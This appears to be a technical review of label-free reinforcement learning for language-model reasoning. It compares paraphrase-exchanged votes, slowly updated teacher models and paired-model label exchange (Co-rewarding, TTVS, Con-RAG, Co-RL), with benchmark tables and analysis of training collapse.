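| Answer key | 82.6 | 87.26 | 54.22 | 47.0 | 77.94 | 22.14 |
| Self-voting, original | 79.8 | 89.76 | 49.09 | 46.8 | 78.77 | 20.48 |
| Self-voting, rewritten | 79.2 | 91.51 | 50.75 | 44.0 | 78.85 | 21.23 |
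| Self-voting, pooled | 80.2 | 93.48 | 49.70 | 48.0 | 80.52 | 21.84 |
| Co-rewarding-I | 81.2 | 93.70 | 51.20 | 50.2 | 79.45 | 23.80 |

Much of the improvement over ordinary self-voting comes from the extra questions. On GSM8K with the Qwen model, Co-rewarding-I beat self-voting on the original questions by 3.94 points, and the pooled control beat it by 3.72. The rewriting instruction turns bare equations into word problems like those in GSM8K, so the rewritten questions may simply be better practice for that test.

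Exchanging labels accounts for the rest, which is 1.0 point on MATH-500 for Qwen and 2.2 points for Llama. These gaps are 5 and 11 questions out of 500, and either could be due to chance. On GSM8K, Llama did slightly worse with exchanged labels than with pooled self-voting.

Co-rewarding-I also did better than answer-key training in some cases, including for the Llama model on MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K is easy enough for a model to do well without an answer key. Another possible reason is that the answer-key run was trained only on the original questions. The paper does not include a run that used the key on both the original and rephrased questions, which would be a fairer comparison.

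The better argument for the method is its stability. With self-voting on MATH, vote accuracy peaked early and then dropped sharply, especially on questions above the easiest level. Under Co-rewarding-I, it held steady for both versions of the questions. The researchers saw this with three Qwen models and concluded that adding rewritten questions does not remove the instability unless the two versions also exchange labels. The self-voting scores in the table probably come from checkpoints saved before the decline, so the gap would be much larger for someone who cannot pick the best checkpoint.

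The KL penalty had a weight of 0.005 in the Co-rewarding-I runs, five times its weight in the paper's slow-teacher runs. The paper says the baselines shared the same setup but doesn't specify which of the two weights they used. If they used the smaller one, the stronger penalty may explain part of Co-rewarding-I's stability.

### Collapse on DAPO-14k

Co-rewarding-I collapsed when Zhang and colleagues trained on DAPO-14k instead of MATH. Its reported scores on MATH-500, presumably from before the collapse, were 78.4% for Qwen3-8B-Base and 73.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Self-voting reached 78.6% and 73.4% on the same data, and training with an answer key reached 86.6% and 83.6%. Only the Llama model scored noticeably higher with Co-rewarding-I than with self-voting, at 46.0% against 42.8%.

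Their explanation is that rewriting changed the DAPO-14k questions less than the MATH questions, so the model had less reason to answer the two versions differently. To check this, they had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, score the originals and the rewrites on three qualities. The table shows the reported differences.

| Training set | Background richness | Vocabulary complexity | Sentence complexity |
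|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 4.91% | 4.79% | 9.05% |
| DAPO-14k | 4.65% | 1.95% | 4.19% |

This is weak support. There are only two data sets, so anything else that differs between them could be the cause. Their scores for background richness are almost equal, although the rewriting instruction is mainly to give each question a new background. The scores also measure how elaborate the text is, but the explanation depends on whether the learner makes different mistakes on the two versions. The share of questions on which the two votes differ would test that directly, but the paper does not report it.

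Other differences between the data sets could explain the collapse at least as well:

- DAPO-14k has nearly twice as many questions, and its runs lasted 300 to 330 steps, compared with 170 to 220 for MATH. He and colleagues found that larger training sets make collapse more likely, and a longer run leaves more time for it. The run on MATH may have ended before a collapse that was on its way.
- DAPO-14k is much harder. In the same paper, a frozen copy of the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base gave correct majority answers to only about 25% of its questions. If the model is wrong on both versions of most questions, exchanging the votes mostly swaps one wrong label for another.
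- The earlier equations for shared drift predict that rewording gives little protection against it. The result on DAPO-14k fits that prediction, and the stability on MATH does not fit it so well.

Results from a third training set, OpenRS, do not show which explanation is right. OpenRS has 7,000 questions, about as many as MATH. After training on it, Co-rewarding-I beat self-voting on GSM8K with both Qwen models, by 8 points with the larger and 20 with the smaller. But with the smaller model, it scored 72.8% on MATH-500, below self-voting's 76.0%. Training with Co-rewarding-I on half of DAPO-14k, or on MATH for twice as long, would distinguish between these explanations better than more test scores would.

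### What rewording cannot change

Yang and colleagues group paraphrase rewards with self-voting because the label still comes from a single model's predictions, and a method the model doesn't know will be missing from its answers to both wordings.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this view. They trained models directly on the 83 AMC contest questions without using the answers, then sampled 64 attempts at each question. With Co-rewarding-I, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 17.3% to 45.8%, but the number of questions it solved at least once fell from 63 to 61. For Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy rose from 21.0% to 53.6%, while the number solved at least once fell from 72 to 70. The models became much more reliable on questions they could already solve sometimes, but the number they solved at least once did not increase. With self-voting, that number rose from 63 to 71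 for Qwen2.5-7B, so exchanging labels between wordings may even have narrowed the range of answers.

The rewriting does bring in some outside help. A stronger model has to understand the question to set it in a new scenario, and its version may be clearer than the original or state a step that the original leaves implicit, as the ribbon question above does by spelling out the addition. Yang and colleagues used an even stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, when they added rewritten questions to their pairs of models.

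This help seems modest. If the rewrites contained many useful hints, training on them alone should have worked better than training on the originals, but it worked slightly worse on MATH-500, with 79.2% against 79.8% for the Qwen model and 44.0% against 46.8% for the Llama model. Even so, a learner with no larger model to rewrite its questions would probably do worse than the main results suggest, given how badly Qwen3-1.7B did as a rewriter.

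*Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a way to train the rewriting model itself. The method samples a group of paraphrases for each question and uses DeepSeek-V3 to check whether each one keeps the original meaning. Paraphrases that fail this check get no reward. Those that pass get more reward for differing from the rest of their group and for exposing factual inconsistency in a model's answers. These rewards address both weaknesses of the rewriting step in Co-rewarding-I because they penalize changes of meaning and encourage variety. However, training depends more heavily on a strong outside model, which has to judge every paraphrase.

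### Variants written by the learner

Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, tried to avoid using a separate rewriting model. Their method, test-time variational synthesis, trains a model on a test's unlabelled questions, as *TTRL* did, and has that same model write new versions of the questions during training.

The learner first produces 32 rollouts on a test question, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If that answer has between 12.5% and 87.5% of the votes, the learner writes several new versions of the question. Questions outside this range get no new versions, since Bai and colleagues regard them as too easy or too hard to be useful. The learner's prompt contains the original question and the pseudo-label, with an instruction to preserve the question's meaning and answer. A filter discards any version longer than 1,024 tokens.

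The model can train on each version separately, with that version's own vote as the label, which is self-voting on a larger set of questions. Alternatively, the algorithm can draw a share of the rollouts from each version, pool them, and take a single vote over the pool.

Pooling the votes on the two versions of the fraction question would give eight votes for 142, six for 109 and two for 43. Both versions would get the label 142, so pooling avoids the bad label that exchanging votes gives the rewritten question. But every rollout again votes on its own label, so the pooled vote is not decoupled.

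Putting the pseudo-label in the rewriting prompt is risky when the label is wrong. If the pseudo-label is 109, the learner has to write a new question whose answer is 109, and the easiest way is to ask for the numerator. The learner would then correctly answer 109 to that version, and those votes could outnumber the votes for 142 in the pool. In the retrieval study, putting the correct answer in the prompt kept paraphrases faithful to the original question, but a wrong answer could pull them away from it.

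Bai and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen3-4B.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 26.5 | 26.3 |
| Self-voting on the test questions, 32 rollouts | 85.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |
| Self-voting on the test questions, 64 rollouts | 86.9 | 65.5 | 45.0 |
| Pooled vote across versions only | 86.4 | 62.6 | 43.9 |
| Self-voting on every version only | 88.4 | 69.8 | 46.6 |
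| Both kinds of update | 90.3 | 71.1 | 48.0 |

The pooled vote alone barely beat ordinary self-voting, and it did worse than self-voting with twice as many rollouts. Self-voting on every version was clearly better, and adding the pooled vote to it brought another 1.3 to 1.9 points. As in the controls for Co-rewarding-I, extra versions of the questions gave a good part of the gain, and agreement between versions added a smaller amount.

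The full method scored higher on average than self-voting on all eight models in the study. With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, its lead grew from 2.3 points on the easiest questions to 8.7 on the hardest. The gains were smaller outside mathematics. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the full method beat self-voting by 0.8 points with one model and 1.0 with another.

These scores depend heavily on the settings. Raising the lower limit on the vote share from 12.5% to 25% lowered Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 score from 90.3% to 86.2%, barely above the 85.0% of self-voting. Removing the lower limit gave 86.4%, and a maximum length of 512 tokens gave 86.1%. The published limits on the vote share are the ones that scored best on MATH-500, and the researchers chose the timing of the two updates by comparing accuracy on the test questions. Both choices require an answer key, and a user without one could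 easily choose settings that lose most of the advantage.

The method also assumes that the model being trained can follow an instruction to rewrite a question. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has had no training in following instructions, could not do this reliably. Bai and colleagues therefore relied on a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to write the examples for the first 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then reached 76.0% on MATH-500, compared with 70.7% for self-voting.

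### Agreement rewards that also use correct answers

The retrieval study mentioned above uses agreement across paraphrases for a different purpose, treating consistency as a goal in itself. Its method, Con-RAG, trains systems that search a collection of documents and answer from what they find. A bank's assistant, for example, should give the same instructions whether a customer asks how to close an account or how to shut it down. When a question has a short correct answer, the researchers include that answer in the reward.

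For each question, a larger model writes several paraphrases, and the learner gives four answers to each of six versions. An answer earns a reward according to how much its wording overlaps with answers to the other versions, and a second term measures its overlap with the correct answer:

reward = α × (average similarity to answers for other paraphrases) + γ × (similarity to the correct answer)

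An answer can get partial credit for partial agreement because this scheme doesn't use a vote. This suits answers several sentences long. To save time, the algorithm compares each answer with only three others.

The Con-RAG paper tests each term alone with Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Exact match requires the whole output to equal the correct answer, while the looser measure only requires the output to contain it. A separate model judges consistency across paraphrases.

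| Reward | Exact match | Correct answer appears | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 42.0 | 58.0 | 73.0 |
| Agreement only | 51.5 | 59.0 | 79.0 |
| Correct answer only | 54.0 | 60.4 | 75.0 |
| Both | 60.0 | 68.0 | 81.8 |

The agreement reward raises exact match by 9.5 points, compared with 12 for the correct answers, but it raises the looser measure by only 1 point. Most of its exact-match gain probably comes from teaching the model to give short answers in a uniform format, which adds no knowledge. The two terms together gain 10 points on the looser measure, far more than either does alone.

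For questions that need long answers, the researchers dropped the correct-answer term and relied on agreement. On ELI5, a set of requests for plain explanations, Llama-3.1-8B's consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7%, and its accuracy, as judged by another model, rose from 74% to 78%. On Natural Questions, consistency rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 59%.

When the reward includes correct answers, the paper recommends training without a KL penalty. Otherwise, it recommends starting with a small penalty and tuning its weight for accuracy on a held-out set, because the agreement reward keeps rising as the penalty gets weaker. Signs of collapse during training are shorter and less varied answers, rapid drift from the reference model, and overlap in wording that rises while accuracy or consistency of meaning falls.

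## Taking labels from a slowly updated copy of the model

When the majority answer to each wording of a question serves as the label for the other, the current model still produces every label. Co-rewarding-II, the second method of Zhang and colleagues, instead takes labels from a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the model. A habit the model learned ten steps ago has barely affected the teacher. Co-rewarding-II stayed stable on DAPO-14k, where Co-rewarding-I collapsed, although those runs lasted only about 300 steps.

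### The procedure

The teacher starts as an exact copy of the learner. Each training step takes a batch of 128 questions and goes as follows:

1. The learner produces eight rollouts on each question.
2. The teacher's weights move a small distance towards the learner's.
3. The teacher produces eight rollouts on each question.
4. A program takes the majority vote of the teacher's eight answers as the pseudo-label.
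5. Each learner rollout earns 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
6. GRPO computes advantages within the learner's group and updates the learner. The teacher's rollouts serve only as votes.

Suppose the learner has started to put 1 in every box. On the fraction question, five of its eight rollouts now end in 1 and three in 142. The teacher lags behind, so five of its rollouts end in 142 and three in 109.

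| Learner's answer | Rollouts | Advantage with its own vote | Advantage with the teacher's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 (correct) | 3 | −1.29 | +1.29 |
| 1 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.77 |

The teacher's label pushes the learner back towards 142, but only while the learner still gives the right answer some of the time. The teacher also does not help on questions where the starting model's majority answer was wrong, because a lagging copy cannot reverse that majority by itself.

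The method doubles the number of rollouts, from 1,024 to 2,048 per step, each up to 3,072 tokens long. It needs no second optimizer and no gradients for the teacher. Ye and colleagues' timings for larger groups imply that eight more rollouts per question would add about 31 seconds to a 54-second step. The teacher's rollouts should add somewhat less time than that, since the learner doesn't train on them.

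A label from a vote of eight is also noisy. In *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept one correct and one incorrect response fixed and redrew the other 15 members of the group 100 times. Under four label-free methods, the same response was sometimes rewarded and sometimes penalized, depending on the draw. Their own method samples a larger pool of responses, computes the reward under many possible groups from that pool, and uses the expected advantage. One version takes its groups from a slowly updated teacher like the one in Co-rewarding-II, so a nearly tied teacher vote leads to a smaller update instead of a full one in either direction.

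### One copy with two jobs

GRPO already keeps a second copy of the model, normally fixed, as the reference for its KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues also use this copy as the teacher, which avoids holding a third model in memory. The copy then needs more computation, because it must generate whole answers as well as score the learner's tokens.

This reuse has a side effect. The KL penalty now pulls the learner towards the teacher, which is itself following the learner, and no longer towards the starting model. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, studied this kind of moving anchor in ordinary reinforcement learning with known rewards. (EMA stands for exponential moving average.) They track the lag, meaning the difference between the learner's weights and the anchor's. In any one direction, while the push from the rewards stays roughly constant, the lag follows

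new lag = (α − ηβλ) × old lag + ηg

Here α is the averaging weight (the share of its old weights that the anchor keeps at each step), η is the learning rate, β is the weight of the KL penalty, λ measures how quickly the KL divergence grows in that direction, and g is the push. The lag stays bounded as long as ηβλ is less than 1 + α in every direction, and it settles at

lag = ηg / (1 − α + ηβλ)

With a fixed anchor, α is 1 and the lag is the learner's total distance from the starting model. It settles at g/(βλ), where the penalty cancels the push and the learner stops. With a moving anchor, the lag also settles, but the anchor keeps moving by (1 − α) times the lag at each step, and the learner moves with it. A moving anchor therefore limits the learner's speed but not its total distance from the starting model.

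That freedom helps when the rewards are correct. With a moving anchor and a more accurate estimate of the KL divergence, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 53.9% on OlympiadBench, compared with 50.8% for standard GRPO. When the rewards come from the model's own votes, the same freedom lets a persistent drift continue. In Co-rewarding-II, both the labels and the penalty therefore resist a sudden jump, but neither firmly limits slow movement in one direction.

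### How fast the teacher moves

At each step, every weight in the teacher becomes

teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × learner

and α follows a schedule over a run of K steps:

α at step k = 1 − (0.9999 − 0.99)/2 × (1 + cos(πk/K))

Zhang and colleagues describe α as rising from 0.99 to 0.9999, but this formula takes it from 0.9901 to exactly 1. The discrepancy changes the figures that follow by about one percentage point. The formula has the same form as the schedule in BYOL, an image-learning method discussed below, whose averaging weight also ends at 1.

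The starting model's share of the teacher is the product of all the values of α. After a K-step run this is roughly e^(−0.00495K), or 37% for 200 steps and 23% for 300. The table shows how the share falls during a 300-step run.

| Step | Averaging weight α | Movement towards the learner | Starting model's share of the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.99% | 99% |
| 75 | 0.992 | 0.85% | 49% |
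| 150 | 0.995 | 0.50% | 30% |
| 225 | 0.999 | 0.14% | 23% |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0% | 23% |

The teacher changes most early in the run and hardly at all in the last quarter. At the end, its weights are a mix of about 23% the starting model, 54% the learner from the first 150 steps, and 23% the learner from the last 150.

This helps because the teacher becomes harder to corrupt later in the run, when the learner has had more time to go wrong. By the earlier estimate, the teacher begins to reinforce a sudden drift once it has picked up 13% of it. At the start of the run, that takes only about 14 steps. If the drift starts after about step 180, the teacher never picks up that much before the run ends.

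The published runs are too short to show much about longer ones. By the same arithmetic, a run of 1,000 steps with these settings would leave less than 1% of the starting model in the teacher, which would then follow a gradual drift in the model being trained much more closely. Zhang and colleagues' longest runs lasted about 330 steps, roughly a third as long as He and colleagues' most stable runs took to collapse. Raising the first value of α from 0.99 to 0.997 would keep the starting model's share at about 23% over 1,000 steps, but the teacher would also take longer to improve.

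An implementer should also check how often the teacher updates. In the formula, it updates once per training step, but the paper's pseudocode puts the update inside the loop over questions. Taken literally, the pseudocode would update the teacher 128 times per step. The starting model's share of the teacher would then fall to 28% after the first step, leaving the teacher with almost no lag.

### Frozen teachers and teachers without lag

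If α is always 1, the teacher never changes. If α is 0, the teacher is the current learner answering a second time, which gives the learner's own majority even more influence than self-voting does.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) faced the same choice in *RLP*, which trains a model on ordinary text by having it write a short chain of thought before it predicts the next word. The reward is the gain in the log-probability of the actual next word over the prediction of a slow copy that writes no thought. If the slow copy gives that word a probability of 0.2 and the model gives it 0.4 after its thought, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. They argue that a frozen copy would become too weak a comparison as the model improved, while a copy with no lag would push the rewards towards zero and "invite degenerate strategies". They chose an averaging weight of 0.999. Tang, Jiang and colleagues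 (2026), in *LoopRPT*, use a weight of 0.995 for a similar baseline in models that repeat their internal computation several times before each word. In both methods the text supplies the correct next word and the slow copy is only a baseline, whereas a slow teacher in label-free training also has to supply the answer.

Zhang and colleagues tracked how often the pseudo-labels were correct on DAPO-14k. When the labels came from a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, around 25% were correct throughout training. This share rose steadily with the updated teacher, while with self-voting it rose briefly and then fell to zero. They saw the same pattern with Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

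The final test scores favour updating too, by smaller margins:

| Training set and model | MATH-500, updated | MATH-500, frozen | GSM8K, updated | GSM8K, frozen | AMC, updated | AMC, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base | 80.8 | 79.2 | 92.42 | 89.46 | 53.46 | 51.51 |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.8 | 47.0 | 79.30 | 78.92 | 22.59 | 22.29 |
| DAPO-14k, Qwen3-8B-Base | 80.6 | 78.0 | 94.01 | 88.40 | 54.37 | 51.66 |
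| DAPO-14k, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.8 | 45.0 | 78.62 | 76.72 | 19.73 | 17.92 |

The updated teacher is ahead in all twelve comparisons. Many of the gaps are small enough that each could be chance (1.6 points on MATH-500 is eight questions), but chance is unlikely to explain all twelve. The experiment can't show why updating helps, because the frozen teacher was also the anchor for the KL penalty, so the comparison changes both at once. Some of the gain could come from the looser penalty that Zhang and Ba describe rather than from better labels. Training with a frozen anchor and an updated label source would separate the two effects, but it would require a third copy of the model.

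A frozen teacher can label all the questions before training starts. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using its majority answers as the answer key during training. Training was much more stable than with self-voting, and the scores were comparable. Shafayat and colleagues conclude that updating the labels during training may not always bring much benefit and can contribute to instability.

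This result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' because the two experiments make different comparisons. Shafayat and colleagues compared stored labels with labels from the current model, while Zhang and colleagues compared a frozen teacher with a lagging one. In Zhang and colleagues' data, too, the frozen teacher did about as well as self-voting, beating its reported scores in eight of the same twelve cases. Those self-voting scores probably come from before any collapse. So a frozen source roughly matches self-voting at its best and removes the need to stop training at the right moment, and a lagging source adds a few points.

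Stored labels also take the least compute, since each question needs only one vote however many times the learner sees it. That vote can use as many rollouts as the available compute allows, although a larger vote doesn't help on questions where the starting model favours a wrong answer. But the labels never improve, and in Wilson and colleagues' experiment old labels gave a much weaker push towards correct answers than current ones.

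A frozen reference can also help detect collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply at the moment of collapse under self-voting. In Co-rewarding-II the reference moves, so the logged KL divergence measures the learner's recent movement and understates its total drift. A trainer who wants this warning sign needs to compare occasional checkpoints with the original model.

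### Results on DAPO-14k

The table gives the main results of Zhang and colleagues on DAPO-14k. AIME24 is a set of 30 harder competition problems.

| Model | Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 72.4 | 27.82 | 20.93 | 3.75 |
| | Answer key | 86.6 | 87.19 | 61.75 | 24.58 |
| | Self-voting | 78.6 | 91.66 | 50.00 | 11.25 |
| | Co-rewarding-II | 80.6 | 94.01 | 54.37 | 16.35 |
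| Qwen3-4B-Base | None | 71.2 | 26.15 | 21.08 | 4.58 |
| | Answer key | 83.6 | 85.14 | 52.86 | 20.63 |
| | Self-voting | 73.4 | 64.06 | 40.81 | 9.17 |
| | Co-rewarding-II | 77.8 | 91.89 | 48.49 | 14.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 39.2 | 65.73 | 10.54 | 3.75 |
| | Answer key | 49.4 | 78.17 | 25.90 | 9.17 |
| | Self-voting | 42.8 | 70.96 | 17.62 | 8.74 |
| | Co-rewarding-II | 49.8 | 78.62 | 19.73 | 8.02 |

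The slow teacher beat self-voting in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Self-voting's validation accuracy collapsed and the slow teacher's did not, so a trainer who used the last checkpoint would see a far wider gap.

Surprisingly, the 8B model scored 94.01% on GSM8K when trained without an answer key, against 87.19% when trained with one. The difference, 90 of 1,319 questions, is too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that GSM8K is an easy test, would account for a label-free method doing well, but not for it doing better than training with the answer key.

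Before training, the 8B model got 72.4% on MATH-500 but only 27.82% on GSM8K, which consists of school word problems. A model that solves competition problems knows enough mathematics for these. Much of the low score probably comes from how the model presents its answers or when it stops writing, which almost any training that rewards a consistent final answer would fix. Self-voting also beat the answer key on this test, with 91.66%. On AMC and AIME24, where knowing the mathematics matters more, the answer key was well ahead of the slow teacher for both Qwen models. GSM8K is therefore the weakest of the four tests for deciding whether a label source can replace an answer key.

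The paper reports that Co-rewarding-II beat the best label-free baselines on DAPO-14k by an average of 12.90% in relative terms, across four mathematics tests and three models. The conference slides of Zhang and colleagues give 7.29% across three tests. Averaging the relative gains over the best baseline in each column of the published table gives about 7% for the three tests and 6% for all four, so the lower figure is more reliable. On MATH-500 with the 8B model, the self-certainty reward scored higher than the slow teacher, with 82.0% against 80.6%.

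### Results elsewhere

The slow teacher's lead over self-voting shrank on easier training data, where there was less to protect against. After training on MATH, the slow teacher scored 1.0 point higher than self-voting on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B-Base and 0.8 points lower with Qwen2.5-7B.

Yang and colleagues ran Co-rewarding-II themselves on the harder levels of MATH, with 12 rollouts per question, and averaged the scores over seven tests of mathematics, programming and science. It beat self-voting with Qwen2.5-7B (55.8% against 54.9%) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (46.6% against 46.1%), but lost with Qwen2.5-3B (45.6% against 47.3%) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (41.8% against 43.1%). On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the slow teacher scored below self-voting with Qwen2.5-7B in both groups' experiments, by 7.2 points in one study and 8.9 in the other. Stability is therefore a stronger reason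 to use a slow teacher than higher peak scores.

In a smaller experiment on how the lag affects the range of answers, Zhang and colleagues trained models directly on the AMC questions and sampled 64 attempts at each. They tested both the slow teacher and exchanged votes.

| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Questions solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 17.32% | 63 |
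| | Self-voting | 44.35% | 71 |
| | Co-rewarding-II | 41.64% | 73 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 20.97% | 72 |
| | Self-voting | 51.36% | 71 |
| | Co-rewarding-II | 49.28% | 76 |

With the slow teacher, both models were right slightly less often on average but could solve more of the questions at least some of the time. One would expect this if the teacher's older, more varied votes slow the learner's convergence on a single answer. The differences are only two and five questions, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but they are in the opposite direction from the Co-rewarding-I results.

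### What prevents collapse in earlier slow-teacher methods

Zhang and colleagues took the idea from image classification and self-supervised learning (training on unlabelled data with targets made from the data itself). The three most closely related earlier methods each have a protection against collapse that label-free reinforcement learning partly or wholly lacks.

Mean Teacher, which Antti Tarvainen and Harri Valpola introduced in 2017, trains a classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The teacher is a running average of the classifier's weights, and the classifier is trained to match the teacher's predictions on the unlabelled images. The two could agree by always predicting "cat", but the true labels are the main defence against this because the classifier would get labelled images of anything else wrong. Co-rewarding-II has no true labels, and its KL penalty only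 slows the model's movement away from its existing behaviour.

Co-teaching, by Bo Han and colleagues (2018), trains two networks at once on data in which some labels are wrong. Each network picks the examples whose labels best fit its own predictions and passes them to the other for training. This works because networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize wrong labels, so the examples that fit well early on are mostly correct. Unlike a slow teacher, co-teaching has labels from outside, most of them right, and two networks that started from different random weights.

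The rule of passing on only confident examples does carry over. In *Beyond the Golden Teacher* (2026), two models make the labels themselves, and each sends the other only its most certain answers, few at first and more in later rounds. A slowly updated teacher could likewise skip questions on which its vote is split, though a unanimous vote can still be wrong.

BYOL, which Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues published in 2020, is the most closely related method because it uses no labels. It makes two altered versions of an image, by cropping or recolouring it, and trains one network, the learner, to predict the output that a slowly updated copy gives for the other version. Producing the same output for every image, known as collapse, would solve this task perfectly. BYOL avoids collapse in practice, although its objective doesn't rule it out. Training changes only the learner to reduce the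 prediction error, and the learner has an extra component, the predictor, that the copy lacks. When the researchers removed the copy's lag behind the learner and changed nothing else, the network collapsed. Yang and colleagues likewise list altered inputs, slow targets and blocked gradients as what prevents collapse in this family of methods.

Blocking the gradient cannot be what protects Co-rewarding-II from collapse. In reinforcement learning the label is always a fixed string by the time the learner updates, so self-voting also blocks the gradient, yet still collapses. Co-rewarding-II has no predictor and shows the teacher the same question as the learner, so only the lag carries over. The lag delays collapse but doesn't make a constant answer any less rewarding. If the learner and teacher both answered 1 to every question, they would earn the full reward indefinitely.

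BYOL also has an easier goal. It needs outputs that differ between images, which a later step with real labels turns into categories. A model trained on pseudo-labels has to give the right answer itself, and a teacher that gives sensibly varied answers can still be wrong on most questions, as the frozen Qwen3-4B-Base was.

*Syn2DRE* (2026), a method for extracting relations between people, places and other entities from documents, uses a running-average teacher with a weight of about 0.995. It warns that a teacher and learner with the same architecture may still confirm each other's mistakes, so it adds a second model with a different architecture and has the two models teach each other.

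## Taking labels from a separately trained model

A slow teacher begins as a copy of the learner, so at the start the two make the same mistakes. A separately trained model makes different mistakes, and it correctly answers some questions that the learner nearly always gets wrong. Taking labels from such a model involves choosing which models to pair, whether the learner's own votes count towards its label, whether the partner also trains, and whether the partner supplies an answer or a score. In Co-RL, the method behind the two-model equations, the partner also trains and supplies an answer, and the learner's own votes don't count towards its label.

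### The Co-RL procedure

Each training step takes one batch of 128 questions and goes as follows:

1. Every model produces 12 rollouts on each question.
2. A program takes the majority vote of each model's 12 answers. In a tie, the answer that came up first wins.
3. Each model takes its label from one partner's vote. Two models simply swap labels. Three or more form a ring, in which each model takes labels from the one before it.
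4. A rollout earns 1 if its answer matches the partner's vote, and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO updates each model separately, using that model's own rollouts and its own reference copy.

The program computes all the labels before updating any model. The models share no weights and exchange only final answers, so they can differ in architecture and vocabulary. The partner never receives the learner's reasoning, so a rollout cannot earn a reward by being persuasive. Each set of rollouts trains one model and labels questions for another, so no model needs extra rollouts. But training two models doubles the compute for someone who wants only one of them.

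Yang and colleagues trained two pairs of models for two passes over the harder levels of MATH. Each pair joined a Qwen2.5 model to a Llama model of similar size. The smaller pair was Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the larger pair was Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their main runs, one model in each pair received the original questions and the other received versions that DeepSeek-R1 had reworded. They checked 300 rewrites, and all kept the original answer. The table gives average scores over seven tests (three of mathematics, three of programming, and the science test GPQA).

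| Model | Untrained | Answer key | Self-voting | Co-rewarding-II | Co-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.4 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.0 | 43.1 | 41.8 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 57.9 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.7 |

Co-RL has the highest average for all four models, even beating training with the answer key by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Its lead over the answer key is uncertain partly because the average includes GPQA, a four-option test on which the untrained models score between 21% and 26%, about the same as guessing. Without GPQA, the answer key is ahead for Qwen2.5-7B, by 63.5% to 62.8%, but Co-RL still beats self-voting for all four models and the answer key for the other three. The answer-key runs also used only the original questions, so the rewording may account for some of Co-RL's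 lead over them.

On MATH-500, the test closest to the training data, Co-RL's margin over the answer key ranges from −0.4 to +2.4 points, or at most 12 questions. Co-RL roughly matched the answer key in these experiments, but claiming that it is better would take more evidence.

The self-voting column overstates how well self-voting performs by the end of training. Its MATH-500 score for Qwen2.5-7B is 74.4%, two points below Co-RL's, but the gap was about 22 points by the end of training, so the published score must come from a checkpoint before the collapse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined steadily under self-voting and also finished about 22 points behind Co-RL. Neither model declined in this way under Co-RL.

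The same method works on models that read images as well as text. Yang and colleagues trained four such models on two data sets each, and Co-RL beat self-voting in six of the eight cases. The gap was largest for Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on one of the sets, where self-voting lowered its average from 51.9% to 48.0% and Co-RL raised it to 54.4%. In the other two cases, Co-RL trailed by less than 0.2 points.

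### Which models to pair

The experiments with Qwen2.5-7B suggest that a learner does not need a partner as good as itself. All scores below are averages over the same seven tests, and none of these runs used reworded questions.

| Source of Qwen2.5-7B's labels | Partner's score before training | Qwen2.5-7B's final score |
|---|---|---|
| Its own vote | – | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fixed | 42.1 | 55.8 |
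| Qwen2.5-3B, also training | 42.1 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also training | 44.7 | 58.2 |
| Answer key | – | 57.9 |

The learner, Qwen2.5-7B, scores 50.4% untrained, which is higher than every partner here, yet every partner produced a better result than self-voting. A weaker model can help because it is still right on some questions that the stronger one misses. In the overlap measurements, Llama alone was right on about 6% of questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the Llama pairing's lead to Llama being from a different model family. That is plausible, but Llama also scores 2.6 points higher than Qwen2.5-3B, so the experiment can't separate the effect of family from that of accuracy.

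Qwen2.5-3B gained less from the exchange than Qwen2.5-7B did. With the 7B model as its partner, the 3B model rose to 47.8%, half a point above its self-voting score, while the 7B model gained 2.5 points over self-voting. If the benefit came mainly from correct labels, the 3B model should have gained more, since the 7B model must give more of them. More likely, the 7B model gained more because self-voting was a worse option for it, as it collapsed under that method. An entropy reward with no partner took the 7B model to 56.7%, 0.7 points below its score with the 3B partner.

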